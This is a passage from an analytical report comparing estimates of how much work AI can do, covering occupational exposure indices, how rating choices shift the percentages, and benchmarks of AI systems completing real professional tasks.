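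O\*NET groups tasks into 39 work activities, and the Goldman economists judged that AI could do 13 of them. O\*NET also rates how difficult each activity is in each job on a scale from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage up to level 4. They then estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks and assuming a share of zero for mainly physical or outdoor occupations. Exposure came to 46% in office support, 44% in law and 6% in construction.

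In the scenario with "much more powerful AI", which could handle harder tasks, the total was 27%, only two points more than in the main scenario. This is probably because the economists had already ruled out 26 of the 39 activities and the physical occupations. Assuming AI could work with robots raised the total to 35%.

They estimated that AI could do 18% of the work worldwide, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. By this measure, if AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four paralegals, that would count as one full-time job, even if all four kept their jobs. Canadian HR Reporter's *'Significant disruption'* reported the figure in its headline as 300 million jobs "at risk".

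In one chart, Hatzius and colleagues set their 25% beside Frey and Osborne's 47% and four other estimates, and label all six as the share of full-time-equivalent employment exposed to automation. The label is wrong for Frey and Osborne's figure, which is the share of people in high-risk occupations.

In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI and other existing technologies could automate activities that take up 60–70% of employees' time. In November 2025 it estimated that already demonstrated technology could in theory automate 57% of American work hours, with software agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. The earlier figure covers many countries and the later one only the US, so the drop doesn't mean that McKinsey lowered its estimate of what AI can do. These are the published estimates closest to Khosla's 64%. They are theoretical limits, and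 McKinsey doesn't present the 57% as a forecast of job losses.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of American pay that goes to skills AI could automate. The researchers, from MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere, listed more than 32,000 skills across 923 occupations and more than 13,000 AI tools. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to do the tasks that require it. Such skills account for 11.7% of pay, and those in technology occupations alone account for 2.2%. The paper gives the value of the 11.7% as about $1.2 trillion, although 11.7% of its $9.4 trillion figure for total pay is $1.1 trillion.

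The 11.7% is a share of pay, not of workers. If the exposed skills belonged to people who earn twice the average, 11.7% of pay would correspond to about 6% of hours. Chopra and colleagues say that their index predicts neither job losses nor when firms will adopt AI.

It is harder to tell whether 11.7% is high or low for what it measures. The researchers call it conservative because they counted only tools already in use in business, but they also call it an upper bound because they assumed that a skill AI can handle in one occupation carries over to others. To check their work against real usage, they sorted the states into three groups, once by use of Anthropic's Claude and once by exposure, and 69% of states landed in the same group both times. That check used the 2.2% for technology jobs, so it provides little evidence about the remaining exposure in offices, finance and administration.

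### Jobs that might go

Goldman Sachs has published three estimates of displacement, and the first two look almost the same. In 2023, Hatzius and colleagues assumed "for illustration" that AI would replace people in any job with at least half of its work exposed, which gave 7% of American jobs. They expected AI to assist in another 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimates that 6–7% of workers would be displaced if firms adopt AI widely. The bank's economists reviewed more than 800 occupations, considering how repetitive the tasks are, how serious an error would be, how closely the tasks depend on one another, and how the value of the exposed tasks compares with wages. Other assumptions gave estimates from 3% to 14%. If firms only extended AI's current uses across the economy and cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, the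 estimate is 2.5%.

Goldman's economists expected unemployment to rise by only half a percentage point, even with 6–7% of workers losing their jobs. These figures are consistent if the losses are spread evenly over ten years and each worker takes nine months to find another job. About 0.65% of workers would then lose their jobs each year, and about 0.5% of the workforce would be out of work for this reason at any moment. That share would be much higher if firms adopted AI quickly or if people took longer to find work.

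In June 2026 the bank raised its estimate to just over 9%. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that AI "could" displace this share, though its headline uses "will eliminate". Joseph Briggs, who worked on all three estimates, expects AI to displace about 15 million workers over the coming decade, according to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026). The bank's economists have argued since 2023 that new occupations will absorb most displaced workers. They also don't expect layoffs to come at a steady pace. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns.

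Boston Consulting Group (BCG) has a higher figure for a shorter period. In 2026 it estimated that AI could eliminate 10–15% of American jobs, or 16 to 25 million, in five years or somewhat longer. It also expects AI to reshape 50–55% of jobs within two to three years. People in reshaped jobs keep them but work differently, so adding the two figures together, or quoting only the larger, would be misleading.

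BCG estimated what share of working time AI could automate in each of about 1,500 roles. The average was 40%, and 43% of jobs were above it. BCG then sorted those jobs by whether AI would replace or assist the worker, and by whether customers would buy more if the product got cheaper.

| Group | Example | Share of US jobs | How BCG counts jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists, demand can grow | software engineers | 5% | none |
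| AI assists, demand is limited | content marketers | 14% | none |
| AI replaces, demand can grow | insurance sales agents | 12% | automatable share × a factor from 0.5 to 1 |
| AI replaces, demand is limited | call centre staff | 12% | automatable share |

If AI could automate 60% of the work of 100 call centre workers, BCG would count 60 jobs as lost. For 100 insurance agents, it would count 30 to 60. BCG's total would reach 10–15% only if AI could automate roughly 60% of the work in the two groups where it replaces people.

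The method overstates losses in one way, because the factor never goes below 0.5. BCG would still count at least half of the automated work as lost jobs, no matter how much more insurance people bought. Its analysts expect some new jobs, but they don't subtract these from the 10–15%.

The method understates them in another respect, because BCG counted a task as automatable only if it is well structured, needs little emotional intelligence and follows rules or precedents. Many people already give AI work that would fail this test, such as drafting a strategy memo. BCG acknowledges that it would need to revisit its analysis if AI could reliably do open-ended work that takes judgement.

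BCG and McKinsey sell companies advice on adopting AI, and Goldman Sachs advises investors on it. Their clients are more likely to pay for that advice if the change is large but manageable. In its article, BCG warns chief executives against cutting too many staff and against changing too little, and a consultant could help with either. This incentive isn't evidence that BCG's numbers are wrong, and BCG explains its method in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic. The ILO, the IMF and the university researchers don't sell AI advice to companies, though Chopra and colleagues thank Anthropic for free use of its models.

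### Which figures disagree

| Source | Year | Question | Unit | Number | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | Could machines do the whole occupation? | US jobs | 47% at high risk | perhaps 10–20 years |
| Arntz and colleagues | 2016 | Could machines do this worker's job? | jobs in 21 countries | 9% at high risk | 20 years |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 2023 | Could AI halve the time for these tasks? | US workers | 80% with at least a tenth of tasks exposed, 19% with at least half | none |
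| Hatzius and colleagues | 2023 | How much work could generative AI automate? | weighted tasks | 25% in the US, 18% worldwide | none |
| McKinsey | 2023 | How much working time could technology automate? | hours | 60–70% | existing technology |
| IMF | 2024 | Is the occupation exposed to AI? | jobs worldwide | almost 40% | none |
| ILO | 2025 | Is the occupation exposed to generative AI? | jobs worldwide | 25%, of which 3.3 points highly exposed | none |
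| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | How many workers would AI displace if firms adopted it widely? | US workers | 6–7% | the adoption period |
| Chopra and colleagues | 2025 | Which skills can existing AI tools handle? | US wages | 11.7% | existing tools |
| McKinsey | 2025 | How much working time could technology automate? | US hours | 57% | existing technology |
| Goldman Sachs, in The News International | 2026 | How many workers will AI displace? | US workers | about 9% | ten years |
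| BCG | 2026 | How many jobs could AI eliminate? | US jobs | 10–15% | five years or more |

Most of these numbers could be true at once. Suppose that, among 100 workers with equal hours and pay, 20 have no exposed tasks, 61 have a quarter of their tasks exposed and 19 have half. Then 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half, which matches what Eloundou and colleagues found. In total, 24.75% of the work is exposed, almost exactly the Goldman economists' figure.

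If employers use AI for three-quarters of the exposed work and it halves the time that work takes, they save 9.3% of all labour. Cutting jobs to match would displace about nine workers in every 100, in line with Goldman's 2026 estimate. If AI were worth using for only 23% of the exposed work, as Acemoglu assumed, it would affect less than 6% of all work, not far from his estimate of 4.6%.

Some of the estimates conflict. Frey and Osborne's 47% and Arntz and colleagues' 9% are both shares of American jobs above the same risk threshold, so at most one of them can be right. Hatzius and colleagues found that 7% of jobs had at least half of their work exposed, while Eloundou and colleagues found 19% in the same year. Part of that gap comes from how they defined exposure, since AI can speed up many tasks it can't do alone.

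The widest conflict is over how much work AI can already do. Chopra and colleagues' 11.7% and McKinsey's 57% are both from late 2025 and describe the US. Excluding robots lowers McKinsey's figure to 44%, which is still almost four times as high. Measuring wages instead of hours can't explain the remaining gap, because office workers earn more than average, so weighting by pay should raise the share that AI software can do. The rest must come from what each team counted as work that AI can do.

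## How rating choices change the percentage

Most researchers decide what counts as work that AI can do by having a person or an AI model label each task from a one-line description. Depending on how researchers choose and add up the labels, the total can range from about 15% of work to more than half.

### From labels to a score

Most researchers use some version of the rubric that Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023. Under that rubric, an insurance adjuster's task of drafting a letter to a customer is directly exposed, because a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes. Checking a claim against the company's records is tool-dependent, because somebody would first have to connect the AI to those records. Inspecting a damaged roof is unexposed.

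A directly exposed task counts as 1 and an unexposed task as 0. A tool-dependent task gets a weight *w*, which the researcher picks from the range between 0 and 1. The occupation's score is then

score = *D* + *w* × *T*,

where *D* is the share of working time in directly exposed tasks and *T* is the share in tool-dependent ones.

Suppose the adjuster has ten tasks that take equal time, of which one is directly exposed, five are tool-dependent and four are unexposed. Her occupation scores 10% if tool-dependent tasks get a weight of 0, 35% if they get 0.5 and 60% if they get 1, even though the ratings of the ten tasks are the same in all three cases.

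The scores also depend on how much time each task takes. If the letters took 40% of her week and the other nine tasks split the rest equally, the three scores would be 40%, 57% and 73%. O\*NET doesn't record hours for each task, so researchers must estimate them. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones, while later researchers have used workers' answers about how often they do each task.

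### 5.5 million workers or 74.1 million

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, measured how much these choices matter across the whole US economy. They had seven freely downloadable AI models label each of O\*NET's 18,796 occupation-task pairs, based on a 2026 system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software.

Each model scored the tasks twice. In one round it was given little more than the task and the occupation. In the other it was also given up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, six facts about working conditions in the occupation, and instructions to split the task into parts and judge it by the part that takes the most time. Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven models' scores using both a plain average and a weighted average fitted to records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

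The results were compared with GPT-4's 2023 labels, which economists still use as the standard benchmark. The table gives how many of the roughly 131 million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight on tool-dependent tasks | GPT-4's 2023 labels | Seven models, with evidence | The same, adjusted to usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
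| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With the 2023 labels, the number of exposed workers grows more than thirteenfold as the weight goes from 0 to 1. The average score rises less, from 15% at a weight of 0 to 35% at 0.5 and 56% at 1. The count exaggerates the change because a small rise in an occupation's score can move all of its workers over the 0.5 threshold. For example, between weights of 0.25 and 0.5, the average rises by ten points while the count more than triples.

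Whatever the weight, the 2023 labels give a share below the 64% of work that Khosla's 2024 claim implies. If AI halved the time for every exposed task, it would save 28% of working time even at a weight of 1. But Khosla was predicting what future AI and robots will do, so labels written about 2023 chatbots can't refute his claim.

The percentage depends less on the weight under the newer labels because they include fewer tool-dependent tasks. GPT-4 rated 41% of tasks as tool-dependent, while the newer models, when given evidence, rated only 12% to 24% that way. Six of the seven newer models also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. The adjusted index therefore counts more exposed workers than the benchmark at a weight of 0 and fewer at 0.5. Depending on the weight, someone could use the same data to report that AI's reach had grown or shrunk since 2023.

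Adding the evidence also reduced the number of workers above the line from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, using the plain average and a weight of 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues supplied the passages, the working conditions and the instructions together, so their results can't show which of the three lowered the scores.

Some occupations' scores changed a lot under the adjusted index. General paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. The new labels give lower scores to work that depends on being present in real time and higher scores to work with documents and data.

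The low scores may be as unreliable as the high ones. The score of 0.21 for court reporters looks too low, because they turn speech into text and software does that well. The adjusted index also gives a rating of unexposed to 24% of the tasks that Anthropic's data show people using Claude for, including documenting patients' medical histories in critical care.

The adjustment itself lowers scores. Only 7.6% of tasks have any recorded Claude use under Anthropic's measure, so the mixture of models that best fits the records gives low scores to nearly every task. Just over half of the weight went to Alibaba's Qwen3, which had the lowest average score of the seven models. The fall from 39.0 to 30.1 million workers is mostly a by-product of this, and Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unadjusted index for describing what AI can do.

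### Why data can't settle the weight

Mouchel and colleagues argue that data can't determine how much a tool-dependent task should count. AI could speed up the adjuster's five tool-dependent tasks if somebody built the software. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot can do for her today should count them as 0, and someone who wants to know what AI could do once the software exists should count them as 1.

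Eloundou and colleagues chose 0.5 to allow for the extra investment that such software needs. This value has become the convention, although it isn't an exact answer to either question.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, scored British jobs and asked which weight best matched workers' own reports of using AI. Leaving out one model with an erratic result, the best-fitting weight averaged about a third but ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.73 depending on which AI model did the rating. An index built with the best-fitting weight predicted AI use hardly any better than one built with 0.5.

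For a forecast, the relevant weight is the share of this software that firms will have built and connected by a given year. Nobody knows that share yet, and it surely differs between a bank and a small building firm. A forecaster who uses 0.5 for every occupation assumes that firms will have built and connected half of the software in each one.

### Checking the ratings against themselves

Records of AI use seem like a good way to test the 2023 exposure ratings. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), 68% of Claude use is for tasks rated directly exposed, and only 3% is for tasks rated unexposed.

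However, Anthropic's usage score for each task depends partly on the 2023 ratings. The score is above zero only if people used Claude for the task at least 100 times and the ratings gave it at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed therefore scores zero however often people use Claude for it, so the usage score can't reveal tasks that the ratings wrongly marked as unexposed.

Mouchel and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at tasks that GPT-4 had rated exposed. If we pick one such task with recorded Claude use and one without, the 2023 labels rank the used task higher 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. For the newer ratings, the figure is 64% to 67%. Only 3% of actual use falls on tasks rated unexposed, so the filter discards little of it, but it makes the old ratings look much better than they are at picking out the tasks people bring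 to AI.

Another weakness of usage records is that they depend on who the users are. Records from a platform popular with programmers will make programming look more exposed than nursing, regardless of how much AI could help nurses. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) swapped one platform's records for another's, kept the rest of the analysis unchanged, and found that the estimated effect of AI on employment changed by a factor of 1.9.

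Asking AI models what AI can do is also somewhat circular. Henseke and colleagues point out that the models were probably trained on many of the same articles about which jobs AI threatens. If those articles are wrong, all the models may be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their answers won't help. The Henseke index agrees about equally well with the 2023 human ratings and with GPT-4's (correlations of 0.76 and 0.75), which is mildly reassuring.

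### Different raters, different levels

Changing the rater can matter as much as changing the weight. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to three newer models. A Northwestern University article about the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, reports that the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%. One model put 3% of occupations at high risk, while another put 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

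Henseke and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on which model does the rating. Nine models, given identical instructions, rated 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another. As in the American data, the cut-off exaggerates the disagreement, since the models' average scores ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46.

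A model's labels can change depending on whether it rates tasks in batches or one at a time. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which rates how far people could hand each task to an AI agent, compared the two methods in a pilot, using batches of 25. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, one Claude model's two sets of ratings agreed at 0.60 and another's at 0.56.

Human raters aren't a fixed standard either. In the 2023 study, people and GPT-4 called similar shares of tasks directly exposed (15% and 14%), but they mostly disagreed about which tasks those were. Their answers about direct exposure matched for 81% of tasks, but about 75% would have matched by chance because both said no to most tasks. These figures imply that, of every 15 tasks people called directly exposed, GPT-4 agreed on only about five.

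### What the task list leaves out

The 50% threshold discards a lot of information. If AI cut the time for all of the adjuster's tasks by 40%, she would save two days a week and her occupation would score zero. If it cut the time by 50%, she would save two and a half days and her occupation would score 100%. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret. When Henseke and colleagues lowered it to 25%, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 rose from 4% to 29%.

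O\*NET's descriptions can also be too general to rate. The human raters in 2023 mostly labelled broad activities without knowing which occupation each one came from. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who pays out cash at a counter, and an online merchant, who does everything on a computer. AI could plausibly do far more of this activity for the merchant than for the cashier.

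Task lists leave out some work. Eloundou and colleagues warn that a job may depend on tacit skills that no task description mentions, and that if occupations don't break down into tasks, their analysis would be largely invalid. In Britain, the 44 activities that Henseke and colleagues rated account for only about a third of working hours. If a job scores 0.4 on that third, its true score could be anywhere from 0.13, if AI can't help with the other hours, to 0.80, if it can help with all of them. Their index best predicts who uses AI when they assume that the missing hours resemble the listed ones. That makes both extremes unlikely, but it doesn't show that the two parts are equally exposed. O\*NET's lists are much more detailed than the British one, but the same uncertainty applies to whatever they omit.

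A fixed list of tasks also can't include work that AI has only just created, such as reviewing an AI's care plan. The list describes American jobs, but researchers apply the scores to other countries. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that these limits compound one another, because the standard scores measure an early-2023 model against an American list of separate tasks.

Newer ratings raise some of the 2023 labels and lower others. In Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index, 18% of the tasks that GPT-4 rated as tool-dependent become directly exposed, because AI systems can now do them without special software. Preparing legal briefs is one example. Another 41% become unexposed, including negotiating union agreements and presenting cases to juries. GPT-4 seems to have rated these tasks as if software could speed up work that depends on people meeting in person. But the seven newer models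 that produced the new ratings are small and were judging much more capable systems, which Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge may make the ratings too cautious.

### Where the indices agree

Rating choices change the ranking of occupations much less than the percentages. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index and the 2023 benchmark rank occupations almost identically (a correlation of 0.92) at any weight from 0.5 to 1. Rank correlations among Henseke and colleagues' nine models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Lowering the threshold to 25% or changing the random seed barely changed the ranking.

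Indices built in different ways also correlate strongly. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.83 between task-based ratings and an older index based on the abilities each occupation needs. Instead of a fixed task list, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) uses the work described in 750 million Chinese job advertisements, scored by fourteen AI models. Its scores have correlations of 0.73 to 0.79 with the published American scores.

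If tool-dependent tasks count for nothing, the rank correlation between the adjusted index and the benchmark drops to 0.54. At that weight, the 2023 ratings place firefighters just above the median occupation, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). This is partly because GPT-4 rated a chatbot as able to halve the time firefighters take to assess a fire and report it by radio. Yin and her colleagues found that their models' rankings barely correlated, possibly because they used the original rubric, which asks for a single label. Henseke and colleagues got rather different rankings from the same model when they asked it for a single label instead of probabilities.

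The agreement between indices is also less informative than it looks. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, finds that two of the most cited scores largely measure how cognitive an occupation's work is. Almost any reasonable method will rank paralegals above roofers, and that ranking would be right whether AI could do a tenth of a paralegal's work or nine-tenths. The ranking can indicate which workers AI is likely to reach first, but it doesn't support either 80% or 5% as the share of their work AI will do.

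Researchers' ranking of jobs by exposure also largely reversed within about a decade, because the technology they were rating had changed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares five measures and finds that the older ones, including Frey and Osborne's, gave higher scores to low-paid occupations, while the newer ones give them to well-paid occupations. Henseke and colleagues' index has a rank correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's.

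## How much real work AI systems can complete

Exposure ratings are judgements about one-line descriptions of work. A more direct method is to give an AI system the work and have someone judge whether the result is good enough. Several research groups now do this, and their scores differ even more than the ratings do. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on one test, but produced acceptable work on 6% of the projects in another.

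### Whole freelance projects

The 6% comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created to measure how much paid remote work AI agents could do from start to finish. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, or Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* collected 550 completed projects from Upwork freelancers and kept 240. One freelancer animated a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company, and another redrew an engagement ring in 3D with a different stone. Each project includes the client's brief and files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost the client $200.

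The AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished product. Three graders compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. A project counts only if the AI does all of it to that standard, so a useful first draft gets no credit.

When Mazeika and colleagues published the test in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got that score, while the same company's Opus 4.8 got 8.3% and GPT-5.5 got 6.3%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so 15.8% probably understates what the best systems can do now.

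Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client, sending the work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models, but a business would use the better set-up too.

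At launch, the most common reason for failure was amateurish quality, which affected 46% of failed projects, while 36% had missing or half-finished parts. Newer failures can be harder to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI grader, which would be much cheaper than three human graders. After the researchers tuned it on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human graders did. Grading this work properly requires opening the files in the right software and inspecting them, and today's agents are weak at that. A company that relied on AI to check AI's work could therefore accept projects that human graders would fail.

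The 15.8% is a share of projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, not of all office work. The researchers left out work that involves dealing directly with the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take months to judge. They included a lot of design, video and 3D modelling, which most office workers never do.

### Reports, spreadsheets and written answers

GPT-5.5 did far better on GDPval, OpenAI's own test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties.

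GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 70.9%, according to DQIndia's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities*. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but its rivals' models did well too.

An 85% score means that experts judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's in 85% of comparisons, not that AI can do 85% of the work in these occupations. It doesn't show whether the AI's work in the other 15% was slightly worse or useless. Because ties count toward the score, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score 60% (40% wins plus 20% ties) if judges called a fifth of the comparisons ties.

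OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, gives no GDPval score. It reports much lower scores on newer tests of professional work, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, MIT researchers Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with more modest tasks. They started from O\*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote one or two realistic instances of each of 6,648 tasks and had five AI models from a pool of 41 answer each instance. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

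Across all 41 models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. Success at the lowest standard, a score of at least 7, ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for the written part of installation, maintenance and repair work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

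Mertens and colleagues project that, if that trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030 at the lowest standard, and on 78–91% at better-than-average quality. Success on the 90-minute tasks would pass 80% around the start of 2027. The researchers treat the projection as an upper bound because developers may not be able to keep increasing the computing power for training as fast as they have so far.

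This is probably the best experimental support for a number like Khosla's, but the 80% applies only to the kinds of tasks tested. If such tasks fill 40% of working hours (an invented figure), an AI that succeeds on 90% of them could do 36% of the work. The test also makes the tasks easier than they are at work. Each prompt contained all the information the AI needed, nobody had to open a file or talk to a colleague, and the models were told to keep their answers under 700 words.

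### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete instead of what share of tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. The models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, but it might finish them in five minutes.

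The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR changed its set of tasks over this period, so the earlier and later figures are only roughly comparable.

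At that pace the horizon would reach a 40-hour week in about two months and a 2,000-hour working year in under two years. It would still cover only software tasks, at a 50% success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which is a much broader claim.

AI models have done worse in METR's experiments on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

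### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | What the AI produces | What counts as success | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | a finished freelance project | a reasonable client would accept it | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| GDPval | one well-specified piece of professional work | experts rate it at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% | April 2026 |
| MIT worker ratings | a short written answer | a manager could use it without edits | over 70% on 90-minute tasks | third quarter of 2025 |
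| METR time horizons | a solution to a task, mostly in software | it passes a check half the time | tasks of up to 27 hours | November 2026 |

Better models can't explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI, because GPT-5.5 was tested on both. The standards for passing are also similar, since graders in both compare the AI's work with a professional's. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the kind of work tested.

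GDPval tasks are well specified. The research group Epoch AI reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third test in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), and concluded that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. A financial analyst might spend a morning finding out which figures her boss wants and whether last year's spreadsheet can be trusted. Whoever turns that job into a test question does much of the difficult work before the AI starts.

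The RLI's projects are less self-contained, but they also come with a finished brief. They are harder because the agent has to operate design, video and audio software and keep many files consistent. For example, a project fails if a house changes shape between two drawings, even if each drawing is good.

The length of a task is a weak guide to whether AI can complete it. On the RLI, AI is no less likely to succeed on tasks that took freelancers longer. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. In the MIT data, a model that succeeds on half of the tasks of one length would succeed on about 43% of tasks ten times as long, compared with about 25% on METR's original tasks. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore can't be converted into a share of office work.

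Checkable answers probably matter more. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. That is harder when success depends on whether a client likes an advertisement. Progress on software might therefore not carry over to other cognitive work, though some of it seems to, since the best score on the RLI, which measures clients' satisfaction, rose more than sixfold in about eight months.

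### One try or sixteen

All these scores measure how often AI succeeds on a single attempt. An employer who permanently hands a task over to AI needs it to succeed nearly every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and the versions in each group differ only slightly, for example in the names used or the arrangement of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. From these results, the paper calculates how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, a total of 16 correct answers.

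The five best models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single try, but got all 16 answers right for 85.8% of the groups on average. Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on all 16 (63.0% against 92.4%).

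If errors struck at random, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time, because 0.978¹⁶ = 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra did better because its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from questions that it sometimes got right. An employer can reduce errors on questions a model sometimes gets right by running it several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help with questions it always gets wrong.

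When one of the twelve best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four versions. So an AI that handled last month's invoices perfectly may still misread one this month that looks almost the same to a person.

These figures exaggerate how often AI fails at easy things, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their panels had got wrong. The human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly when working alone with pen and paper. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single try. A person with 90.8% accuracy would answer four questions in a row correctly about 68% of the time.

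Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misreading the direction of an arrow, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Giving a model more time to think helped much less with these than with maths. Poor visual perception may be one reason for the low RLI scores, since many RLI projects involve pictures, video and 3D models.

### Errors over many steps

Most jobs involve many steps, and one error can spoil the result. If a system succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

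| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To complete 80% of 20-step jobs, an AI system would need to get 98.9% of steps right. An improvement of four percentage points per step, from 95% to 99%, more than doubles the share of 20-step jobs it can finish. That may be part of the reason scores on long tasks can rise so suddenly.

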